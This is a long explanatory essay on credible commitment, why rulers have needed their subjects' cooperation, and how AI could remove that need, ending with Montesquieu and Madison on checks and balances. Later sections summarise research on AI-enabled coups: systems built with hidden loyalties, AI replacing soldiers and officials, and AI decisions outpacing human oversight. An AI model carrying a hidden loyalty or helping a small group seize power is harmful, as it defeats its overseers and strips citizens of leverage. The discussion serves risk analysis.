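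Interest rates give the original thesis little support in the short run. Sussman and Yafeh, in a reply also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest Britain paid as a risky borrower stayed high after 1688 and even rose. British rates remained high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less.

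The amount borrowed is better evidence for North and Weingast's argument than the interest rate. A government whose debt grows sixteenfold during a war would normally expect to pay much higher interest. But lenders may simply have been reassured by the higher taxes. Clark puts government spending at 2.2 percent of national income between 1600 and 1688 and at more than 10 percent soon afterwards. Those taxes also depended on the constitution, however, because Parliament had been unwilling to fund the Stuarts without limits on their power.

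A parliament that can punish default may not want to, because lenders gain from repayment while other people pay the taxes that fund it. A parliament full of taxpayers might prefer to default. In *Partisan politics and public debt*, Stasavage (2007) found statistical evidence that Britain's credibility depended more immediately on which party governed than on its institutions. The government's creditors belonged to a broad Whig coalition, whose leaders could make their members vote together. Britain's new finances became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began their long dominance. In a book on the same subject, Stasavage doubts that English institutions would have helped France much, because the balance of parties there was less favourable to lenders. His findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the number of vetoes alone made governments credible, since lenders seem to have felt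 safest when one party held most of them.

A believable promise to lenders can be a bad deal for other people. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) mentions scholars who think rule by merchants was the key to good credit in early modern Europe, and others who think a narrow electorate helped nineteenth-century governments repay. In England, almost all the extra government spending after 1688 went on war.

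The evidence supports only a narrower version of the original thesis. Most private property was fairly safe before 1688, and lenders took decades to offer Britain low rates. But the Stuarts had repeatedly cheated their lenders, and after 1688 a king could no longer do that alone. The state then borrowed on a scale no Stuart had managed, and its credit was best when its lenders had political allies in power. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, similarly gives most of the credit to a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown.

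### A leader needs followers who could bring him down

Leaders also owe debts to the people who helped them win power. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) treats the temptation to deny these debts as a central problem of politics.

A rebel might promise ten captains an estate each if they put him on the throne. After the victory he could refuse to pay one of them, since the other nine could easily subdue the man he cheated. Each captain knows he could be that man, so none has much reason to fight. The rebel has some reason to pay, because he will need help against the next rival, but Myerson's model implies that a leader whom no third party can judge will still recruit only limited support.

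The leader can do better by organising his supporters into a royal court that could bring him down, where the captains meet and see how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, they all stop trusting him, and he faces his next rival without an army. The other nine have reason to desert him even if they feel no sympathy for the tenth, because each has learned what the leader's promises are worth and nobody wants to be the last man defending him. He could now lose the throne for refusing one captain an estate, so the captains can believe his promises. In a stricter version of the model, which allows for renegotiation, a leader without such a check can't recruit anyone.

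Myerson's model shows that a leader might want a check on himself before anybody forces one on him. The argument is mathematical and does not measure how often real leaders behave this way.

### Dictators who share power

Many dictators set up parties, legislatures and advisory councils that could constrain them. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, explain this by the secrecy of authoritarian politics. A dictator's allies often can't see whether he is taking more than his share. They may rebel over a false rumour or miss a real grab for power until it is too late. Regular meetings in these institutions give the allies better information, which makes it easier to share power and helps the regime survive.

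Boix and Svolik add that this works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If they can't, the meetings may continue, but the dictator has no reason to care what happens in them.

England's medieval barons had the means to carry out such a threat. Koyama explains that a lord could formally withdraw his loyalty from the king without committing treason, and that kings executed no English earl for open rebellion between 1076 and 1306. The barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 wanted to make him honour his obligations, and had no plan to abolish the monarchy. Koyama and his co-authors found that a baron was more likely to join the rebellion if rebels in his family network held more castles, which a king could not easily seize. By the sixteenth century, artillery had made castles nearly useless, great lords found it harder to keep private armies, and Magna Carta seemed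 to matter less.

Some institutions look like checks but give nobody the means to resist. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) report that more than three-quarters of authoritarian regimes had a legislature, both during and after the Cold War, while fewer than one in six allowed regional autonomy. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens those who might challenge him.

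That is also why many rulers refuse to share power. Paine points out that a rival can use his share to threaten the ruler, so sharing power does not clearly solve the commitment problem. In a second paper, *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008), Myerson describes a similar trade-off with investors. When people can speak and organise freely, a ruler who seizes a factory risks a scandal that could remove him. Investors feel safer, so they invest more and he collects more tax, but he is also more likely to lose office. The king in the loan example gained 20 from a parliament that could punish him for defaulting, but he might still reject that parliament if it could also depose him over something else.

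### Why the victims cannot buy a tyrant out

If a dictator rules wastefully, his subjects ought to be able to pay him to stop. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will get rid of waste, no matter who holds the legal rights at the start. A laundry that loses 100 from a factory's smoke can pay the factory 50 to fit a filter that costs 30, and both gain. By the same logic, a dictator whose sugar monopoly earns him 30 and costs everyone else 100 should be willing to sell it back to them for 50.

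In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explains why such sales tend to fail. The laundry can sue if the factory takes the money and fits no filter, but nobody can force a dictator to keep his contracts. If his subjects pay first, he can keep the 50 and bring the monopoly back next year. Giving up power would make his promise believable, but then his subjects would control the state and he could not make them pay him. Whoever moves first has to trust the other, so the waste continues even though everyone knows about it.

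Acemoglu argued that people may keep harmful institutions for centuries without being mistaken about them, because those in power would lose from reform and nobody can make a believable promise to compensate them. He did not think this explained every bad policy, since leaders are sometimes mistaken about what works.

A foreign government can sometimes enforce a deal that nobody inside the country can, but it can also change its mind. In 2003 Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in return for asylum in Nigeria. In 2006 Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court later convicted him of war crimes. A dictator who receives a similar offer now has less reason to trust it. Rival states also have trouble making believable promises to each other, because no government above them can enforce those promises.

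### Votes in place of promises

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and James Robinson used the commitment problem to explain why European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century. Poor people vastly outnumber rich ones but can seldom act together. Now and then, a bad harvest, a lost war or a revolution abroad makes a revolt possible for a while.

Suppose the poor could gain 40 by revolting this year, and the rich can give them at most 15 a year. The rich would promise 15 a year for the next ten years, but by next year the danger will have passed and they will have no reason to pay. The poor therefore count only the first 15, which is less than 40, and they revolt. The vote solves this problem because it lets poorer people choose governments that will tax and spend in their favour even in years when there is no threat of revolt. The rich can still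 take the vote away, but that usually requires a coup, which is riskier than stopping the payments.

A frequent threat of revolt can therefore make democracy less likely. If the poor could threaten revolt every second year, the rich would have to pay them 15 each time, or 75 over a decade. The poor would accept that much, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that this could explain why imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

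Other economists explain the extension of the vote without assuming that elites feared revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to offer public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015) contains a model in which competing elites adopt elections to share power among themselves, even without a threat of rebellion or any redistribution. But that model addresses why elections exist, while Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to know why poorer people got to vote in them.

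### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the revolt theory in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). From the summer of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks, often after sending letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was fought largely over parliamentary reform, and the reformers' victory led to the Reform Act of 1832.

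Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that reformers won a larger share of the seats in 1831 where there had been more riots. This comparison between places is stronger evidence than the fact that unrest came before reform, which could be a coincidence. It shows that frightened voters chose reform, but it can't show that they did so because they knew a promise of higher wages would not be believed. Some may only have wanted a new government that could restore order.

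Aidt and Franck later studied how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the reform bill in principle by a single vote. Fear played a smaller role here than in their earlier work. They found that peaceful campaigning and public support for reform had swayed members, and that some voted for the bill because their own counties would gain seats. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence had none.

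The Act fits the theory only loosely, because it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men and not to the labourers who had rioted. Reform may still have made a revolution less likely by separating the middle classes from the poor, but that is a different bargain from the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and sentenced about 500 to transportation to Australia. In 1834, when the riots were over, the reformed Parliament made relief for the poor harsher.

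## Why rulers have needed their subjects' cooperation, and how AI could end that

Subjects have usually had leverage over their rulers, even without the rare and dangerous step of revolt, because rulers needed them. A king needs money, people to grow food, men to fight and clerks to keep the accounts. The people who supply these things can hold some of them back by hiding grain from the tax collector, working slowly, deserting or moving away, so a sensible king will offer them something in return for cooperating. If he could get the same things from machines, he would have much less reason to offer anything.

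### Government by opinion

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. The governed always have force on their side because they far outnumber their rulers. Hume concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them, meaning what people believe about their government. People may believe that it benefits them and that no government they could easily replace it with would be better. They may also believe that it has a right to rule, often just because it is old, or that everyone has a right to their property.

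Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. He is one man, and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". People fear him only because others carry out his orders, and those others cannot all be obeying out of fear of him.

A ruler's need for cooperation gives most subjects less leverage than it seems to. Hume thought that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. A ruler can therefore stay in power with only his guards' support. Everyone else has leverage only if they can act together, if the ruler needs something else from them, or if the guards care what happens to them.

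### What rulers give in return for taxes

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Tilly (1985) compared Europe's early rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. Rulers fought wars to hold off their rivals. To fund these wars, they had to take money from the people under their control, which required tax collectors, courts and account books. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, the authorities made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Resistance achieved more when it had powerful allies. Tilly thought the gentry's mobilisation against Charles I changed English institutions far more than any popular rebellion under the Tudors.

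Rulers who got their armies from elsewhere could skip this bargaining. Tilly observed that many states founded in the twentieth century received weapons and training from foreign patrons. Their generals owed little to the local population and easily overpowered every other organisation in the country. He admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a hypothesis that rulers concede less when they can get what they need without their subjects' help.

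Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that governments seeking revenue may defer to citizens' views on policy to make them more willing to pay, and that citizens gain more from such bargains when their assets are more mobile. Suppose a farmer and a wool merchant each own 100, and the king taxes both at 40 percent. The farmer can't move his field, so the king collects 40 whether or not he consults the farmer. The merchant can send 60 abroad, which leaves the king with 40 percent of the remaining 40, or 16. If a say in foreign policy would persuade the merchant to keep everything at home, the king gains 24 by granting it.

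Even a selfish ruler may look after his subjects. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asked why people in 1920s China might prefer a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who came and went. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then stop producing more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out, as the warlord did, can steal from the same people every year, so he benefits when they produce more.

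Suppose the people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces that by 1. A tax of 100 percent raises nothing, a tax of 75 percent raises about 19, and a tax of 50 percent raises 25, the most the bandit can get. At that rate he receives half of any increase in production, so he will spend 10 on a road if it raises production by more than 20. He won't build a road that costs 10 and adds 15, although the people would gain from it overall. Olson added that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will behave like a roving bandit and confiscate whatever he can.

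In Olson's account, subjects get roads and order without having to bargain for them. The settled bandit who rules them looks after them for what they produce, much as a farmer looks after his cows for their milk. If AI could produce the same things more cheaply, he might stop looking after them.

### How many people a ruler has to satisfy

A ruler may need taxes from millions of people but political support from only a few of them. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) built a theory on this difference in *The Logic of Political Survival*. They call everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader the "selectorate", and the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power the "winning coalition". The coalition might be nearly half the voters in a democracy, but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

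The size of the coalition affects how the ruler spends money. Suppose he has 1,000 to spend. He can divide it among his supporters, or he can build a clean water supply that is worth 5 to every person in the country. With 20 supporters, each would get 50 in cash, so they prefer the cash. With 200, each would get 5, so the two options are equally good for them. With 10,000, each would get only 0.1, so they prefer the water, and everyone else gets it too. On this theory, even if democratic leaders are no kinder than dictators, they provide public goods because bribing half the country would cost too much.

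A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also needs fewer rewards to stay loyal. If a challenger could choose his own few dozen supporters from millions of party members, the current supporters would probably not be among them, so they accept less from their current leader.

The statistical support for the theory is disputed. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data and reported that most of the main results disappeared once they properly controlled for democracy. The theory's proponents replied with new tests that they said still supported it. Coalition size and democracy are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate, and outsiders can't count a dictator's essential supporters with much confidence.

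### Governments that live on oil

States funded by oil are a test of what happens when rulers stop needing taxpayers. Extracting oil takes few workers, and a government that owns the wells can fund itself from the proceeds. Political scientists call a state that relies mainly on such income a rentier state.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments could keep people content with low taxes and generous spending, they could afford more repression, and their wealth did not bring the changes in education and work that often precede democracy.

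Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* A country may depend on oil because bad government keeps its other industries from prospering, so dictatorship could cause oil dependence. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with some records going back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They generally found no such effect, and in some tests resources were associated with slightly more democracy.

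Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980. Their explanation fits the bargaining argument well, because oil shouldn't make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers until he gets the money from it. But they split the period after seeing the earlier results, so their finding is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but there is less reason to think it turns democracies into dictatorships.

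Rulers who live off natural resources can still treat their subjects very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI, Drago and Laine (2025) quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think that oil rulers share their wealth when they face a believable threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced one, which gave his subjects some leverage even though they had little as taxpayers.

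### Scarce workers after the Black Death

If rulers treat people well because they need them, a sudden shortage of people should improve the survivors' position. The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years, and in England the survivors did gain. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level and keep workers where they were, but landlords broke it to attract each other's tenants. By the mid-1400s a labourer's pay bought perhaps twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared.

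Open revolt did less for them. In 1381 rebels marched on London, and Richard II promised to free the serfs. He withdrew the promise within weeks, once the rebels had gone home and could no longer hold him to it.

East of the river Elbe, landlords instead tied peasants to the land over the next three centuries and made them work several days a week without pay. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village, and a Russian code of 1649 removed the time limit on hunting down runaways. The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of workers can have this effect. When land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landlords who compete for workers have to pay them well, so they gain a great deal if the state helps them stop workers from leaving.

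The outcome seems to have depended on whether peasants could resist or get away. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western German villages had managed common land and chosen their own officials for centuries, while the newer villages in the east had weaker institutions and landlords with more control over them. Eastern towns were also fewer and weaker, so a runaway had fewer places to go.

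The comparison is imperfect, because eastern serfdom spread mostly a century or more after the plague, when western cities were buying eastern grain. Izdebski and colleagues (2022) used ancient pollen to show that farming in Poland kept expanding through the plague years, so the plague may not have made labour scarcer there. Still, eastern landlords clearly needed their serfs, and American planters needed their slaves, but a ruler's need for people's work gives those people leverage only if they can withhold it.

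### Leipzig, October 1989

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and hospitals had prepared for gunshot wounds. Some militiamen had not turned up. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. The acting head of the local party called Berlin for instructions and did not get a clear answer in time. He pulled the forces back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

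The government still had its weapons that evening, but using them required dozens of people to act, and enough of them hesitated. The marchers included their neighbours and colleagues. The Soviet Union had also made clear that its troops in East Germany would stay in their barracks, so the party no longer had the outside support that Tilly thought freed such governments from needing their own people's cooperation.

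Four months earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The army arrested him and sent others, who killed hundreds of people and perhaps many more. One man's refusal does little if the ruler can replace him. In Leipzig, people from the militia up to the party leadership shared the doubts, and the East German government had nobody more reliable to send.

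### If machines could supply all three

Dean Ball thinks AI could free rulers from all of these constraints at once. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and now leads a policy team at OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay published in August 2026 as his own view, Ball describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain in which rulers needed the willing cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers and police, data centres could produce the revenue, and software could do much of the officials' work. The public might then have little or no bargaining power. Elections could still continue, which is one reason he thinks the danger goes deeper than any party's policies.

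Ball cites Hume but inserts the word "popular" before "opinion". Hume's emperor could ignore popular opinion as long as he kept the good opinion of his guards. Many rulers have done without public consent, so it has been less necessary than Ball's version suggests. But every ruler has needed the cooperation of some armed people, so AI would be new mainly in removing that requirement.

### Revenue without taxpayers

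Drago and Laine expect AI to affect most countries the way oil has affected the worst rentier states, which they call the intelligence curse. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a government's hold on power. If AI does people's jobs better and more cheaply, schools no longer produce future taxpayers, and governments lose one reason to fund them. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as some critics reply, this won't help if nobody with money has an incentive to pay those teachers.

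This could go beyond neglect. Suppose Olson's bandit collects 25 a year in tax from his subjects' farms, and a data centre on the same land would bring him 200. He would then gain by evicting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises the same possibility, that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials in an economy that looks rich.

Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands. Clan chiefs had once valued tenants as fighting men, but after the government crushed the rising of 1745 they had no more use for private armies, and sheep soon earned them more than tenants did. Landlords cleared whole valleys. Many moved their tenants to the coast to gather seaweed, which was burned to make industrial chemicals, and supported restrictions on emigration to keep these workers. When seaweed prices collapsed in the 1820s and landlords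 no longer needed the labour, they began paying tenants to leave for Canada.

Norway is a counterexample. It draws about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and has put its oil wealth into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of a state's revenue that comes from companies, which averaged 11.5 percent in rich countries in 2022. But Norway and Congo depend on resources almost equally, so that share isn't much use for predicting how a government will treat its people.

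Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This should somewhat reassure people in today's democracies, which would start where Norway did. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and no country has tested whether a democracy survives when the state needs almost nothing from its people.

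Wide ownership of capital might also solve the problem. If every citizen owned shares in the companies that run the machines, people would still have incomes and the state would still have taxpayers. But a share is a legal claim, worth something only while a court enforces it. A government that needed nothing from the shareholders could tax the dividends away or cancel the shares. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might stay rich through ownership or state payments and still lose their influence over what the economy produces. Ownership would help more if it came with votes that could remove the managers, and if no single government or company could take those votes away.

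If Bates and Lien are right, the owners of data centres would gain the leverage that workers lose. A finished data centre is about as hard to move as a field, but its owner can choose where to build the next one. Governments that depend on AI revenue would therefore have reason to listen to those owners, as medieval kings listened to wool merchants. Power might stay dispersed among governments and a few companies while most people had no share in it.

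Goodwill might still be enough to support everyone in a very rich economy, where keeping people comfortable could take a far smaller share of the total than players give away in laboratory dictator games. Drago and Laine doubt this would last, because a state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals. That pressure seems strong when rivals are close and weak when one country has a long lead. Either way, the recipients could not enforce the terms of their support, like the slave with the kind master.

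### Force without soldiers

The number of people a ruler needs to fight has changed before. Drago and Laine cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024). Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantries, and after it spread, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change, since a few people might control a large force.

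In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. They worry that AI could end this in three ways. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which other institutions would then adopt without knowing about it. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advice and inventions against everyone else.

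Drago and Laine describe rulers who gradually lose interest in their people as the tax base changes. An AI-enabled coup could come much earlier, while most people still have jobs and pay taxes, because the plotters would only need to be able to act without human helpers. Strikes might not stop them afterwards if machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him with machines and, unlike Myerson's rebel leader, would then have no captains who could desert him.

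Davidson and colleagues describe coups that use AI better than the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, which was far beyond the systems of 2025. They don't claim to know how many people would attempt one. Their argument also depends on machines that can do physical work, and armies were still far from replacing soldiers with them. Russia and Ukraine had built drones by the million by 2025 and were still struggling to recruit enough soldiers. Even a fully automated army would need chips, fuel and repairs, so the people who supplied these could still refuse, unless machines had replaced them too.

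Competition among AI suppliers, which some people hope would preserve a check on power, protects a government from its suppliers better than it protects citizens from their government. If several companies provide a country's military AI, one executive with a hidden agenda controls only part of it, and Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from more than one supplier for this reason. But competition also makes a supplier's refusal to follow government orders less effective. If three companies could each supply the whole army, a government turned down by one can go to the other two. The refusal would stop the government only if the army could not work without all three.

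### Administration without officials, and the pace so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. They think that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A police officer, for example, can decline to arrest someone, and a clerk can bend a rule that would ruin a family. If an automated office is cheaper and faster, each government has reason to adopt it, especially if its rivals already have. Politicians might still pass the laws, but they would increasingly rely on AI to draft and explain them.

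Losses in one area would speed up losses in others. Companies that replaced their workers would have more money to influence politics, and citizens with less income would be less able to resist. In Drago and Laine's account, powerful people are still in charge at the end, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even they might lose control, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to supervise. For example, a president who replaced his whole civil service with AI might no longer be able to tell what his government was doing.

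*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Wars, shortages, accidents or political resistance could disrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance, since firms and states that keep humans in charge would lose to those that don't. This is persuasive for a small firm in a crowded market, but large states have more room to be inefficient, and all of them already are to some extent.

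Adoption has been slow in most workplaces, but not all. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI had displaced workers in general. The consultancy McKinsey reported in August, in *The state of AI in 2026*, that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

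AI companies have moved much faster. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

As of autumn 2026, governments still depend on human workers for nearly everything. Drago and Laine list several reasons why the change could remain slow, including regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers. But employment figures can show the change late, because a worker may lose leverage before she loses her job. Once her employer could replace her with a machine for less than her wage, and would do so, she can no longer win a rise by threatening to leave, even if the company never buys the machine.

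### Rules made while people still have leverage

If rulers stop needing their subjects' cooperation, institutions that people built beforehand might still protect them. States already treat pensioners well, despite no longer needing them to work or fight, because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to be old one day. But pensioners' votes count because human officials respect the result and human soldiers would probably refuse to overturn it, so pensioners still depend on the cooperation of people whom the state does need.

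Elites may have granted the vote to prevent revolution. If AI made coups easier and revolts hopeless, people would still have a legal right to vote, but elites could take it away more easily. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a ruler in Oman who shared his wealth under threat could return to repression if the threat disappeared.

This is a reason to act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up its own development. Before then, nobody knows for sure who will come out ahead, so each party has some reason to accept limits that would also bind the others. Workers, officials and soldiers can also still refuse to cooperate. For example, a union that wants a guarantee against replacement has to win it while a strike would still hurt the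 employer. The union also needs someone who can enforce the guarantee after strikes stop working.

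## How separate offices check one another, and when they fail to

A guarantee does little unless someone has both the means and a reason to enforce it. Constitution writers have tried to provide both by dividing the state's power among officials who each lose something if another takes too much. Political scientists call this checks and balances.

### The right to reject

The French judge and philosopher Montesquieu gave the classic account in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought experience showed that anyone with power is apt to abuse it, so "power should be a check to power". He separated the power to make laws, the power to carry out public decisions such as war, and the power to judge crimes and disputes. A ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can write a tyrannical law to enforce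 it tyrannically. If he also judges cases, he can ruin any citizen he chooses.

Montesquieu also distinguished a right to resolve, which means making or amending a decision, from a right to reject, which means annulling someone else's. In lawmaking, he wanted the king to have only the right to reject. He argued that liberty would be lost if the king could make laws, and that the legislature would soon strip the king of his powers if he couldn't reject them. He also wanted the legislature to grant taxes and command of the army one year at a time, because a king with permanent taxes would no longer depend on it. This is the bargaining argument applied inside a government, since each branch repeatedly needs the other's consent.

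Separate offices are not enough to check power if the same group fills them all. In Venice, different bodies made the laws, carried them out and judged cases, but they all drew their members from the nobility, so Montesquieu thought they formed almost a single power. He took England's constitution as his model of a free one, though he declined to examine whether the English actually enjoyed the liberty their laws established.

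### Madison's design

James Madison took up these ideas in newspaper essays defending the proposed Constitution of the United States, which opponents said mixed the three powers. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison answered that Montesquieu had never objected to some mixing, since the English king could veto laws and appointed the judges. Madison read Montesquieu as warning against the same hands holding the whole of two powers. He defined tyranny as the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many", even if those hands were elected.

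He described the mechanism in *The Federalist 51* (1788), and some writers now want to copy it for the control of advanced AI. It has three parts:

1. Officials in one branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their posts and salaries.
2. They need "constitutional means" to resist the others, such as a veto.
3. They need "personal motives" to use those means.

Madison expected ambition to give officials a motive to resist encroachment by other branches. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important himself, so he has reason to resist even if he cares nothing for liberty. The check fails if officials lack the motive, the means or the independence to resist. A judge who can strike down laws may not dare to do so if the president can dismiss her. Madison generally wanted each branch to be chosen independently of the others, but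 he made an exception for judges because the job needs special qualifications. He thought permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

Madison thought the legislature would be the strongest branch of a republic, so he wanted to split it in two and strengthen the executive. But he had doubts about an absolute veto, because a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

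These checks don't protect a minority if one majority controls every office. Madison had addressed that problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787). He defined a faction as a group united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or the community's interests. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but he relied on the size of the country to restrain a majority one. A large republic contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. For example, debtors who want to abolish debts might take over one state but would struggle to take over the whole union.

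### Parchment barriers

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison asked whether written limits on each branch, which he called "parchment barriers", would be enough. Virginia's constitution required the three powers to stay separate, but the legislature controlled the other branches' pay. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that legislators were deciding disputes that belonged in court, and added that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. In Pennsylvania, an official council found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and passed many laws without first printing them for the public to consider. Madison chose both examples to support his case, although members on both sides of the council accepted most of the facts about Pennsylvania.

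Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have since tested written rights with data from well over a hundred countries, in a 2016 article and their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*. They found that constitutional protection tended to go with greater government respect for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form political parties and trade unions. They found no similar effect for rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression, or for bans on torture. They argue that a union has members, money and lawyers it can use to fight for its survival, while a torture victim usually has none of these. The means and motives that Madison wanted each office to have for resisting the others seem to matter outside government too.

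The data can't show which came first. A government that already meant to tolerate unions may have been more willing to promise to do so in its constitution. Chilton and Versteeg also thought organisations could slow a determined government more often than they could stop it.

### Who enforces the rules on the enforcers

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, offered a solution to Hobbes's problem that any judge placed over a ruler would need another judge above it. In his model, rulers respect limits because citizens would jointly resist if they didn't. But a ruler can rob some citizens and bribe the others not to resist.

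Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned Weingast's model into a laboratory game. A ruler can take 6 from a citizen, but he destroys half of it, so he gains only 3. He fails only if both citizens resist. Suppose he robs Eva and gives 1 of his 3 to Tom, and that a citizen who resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works.

| Who resists | Eva | Tom | Ruler |
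|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Only Eva | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| Only Tom | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Tom does better by standing aside, whatever Eva does. Eva can see this, so she doesn't waste 1 on resisting alone. The ruler gains 2, while the three of them together lose 3.

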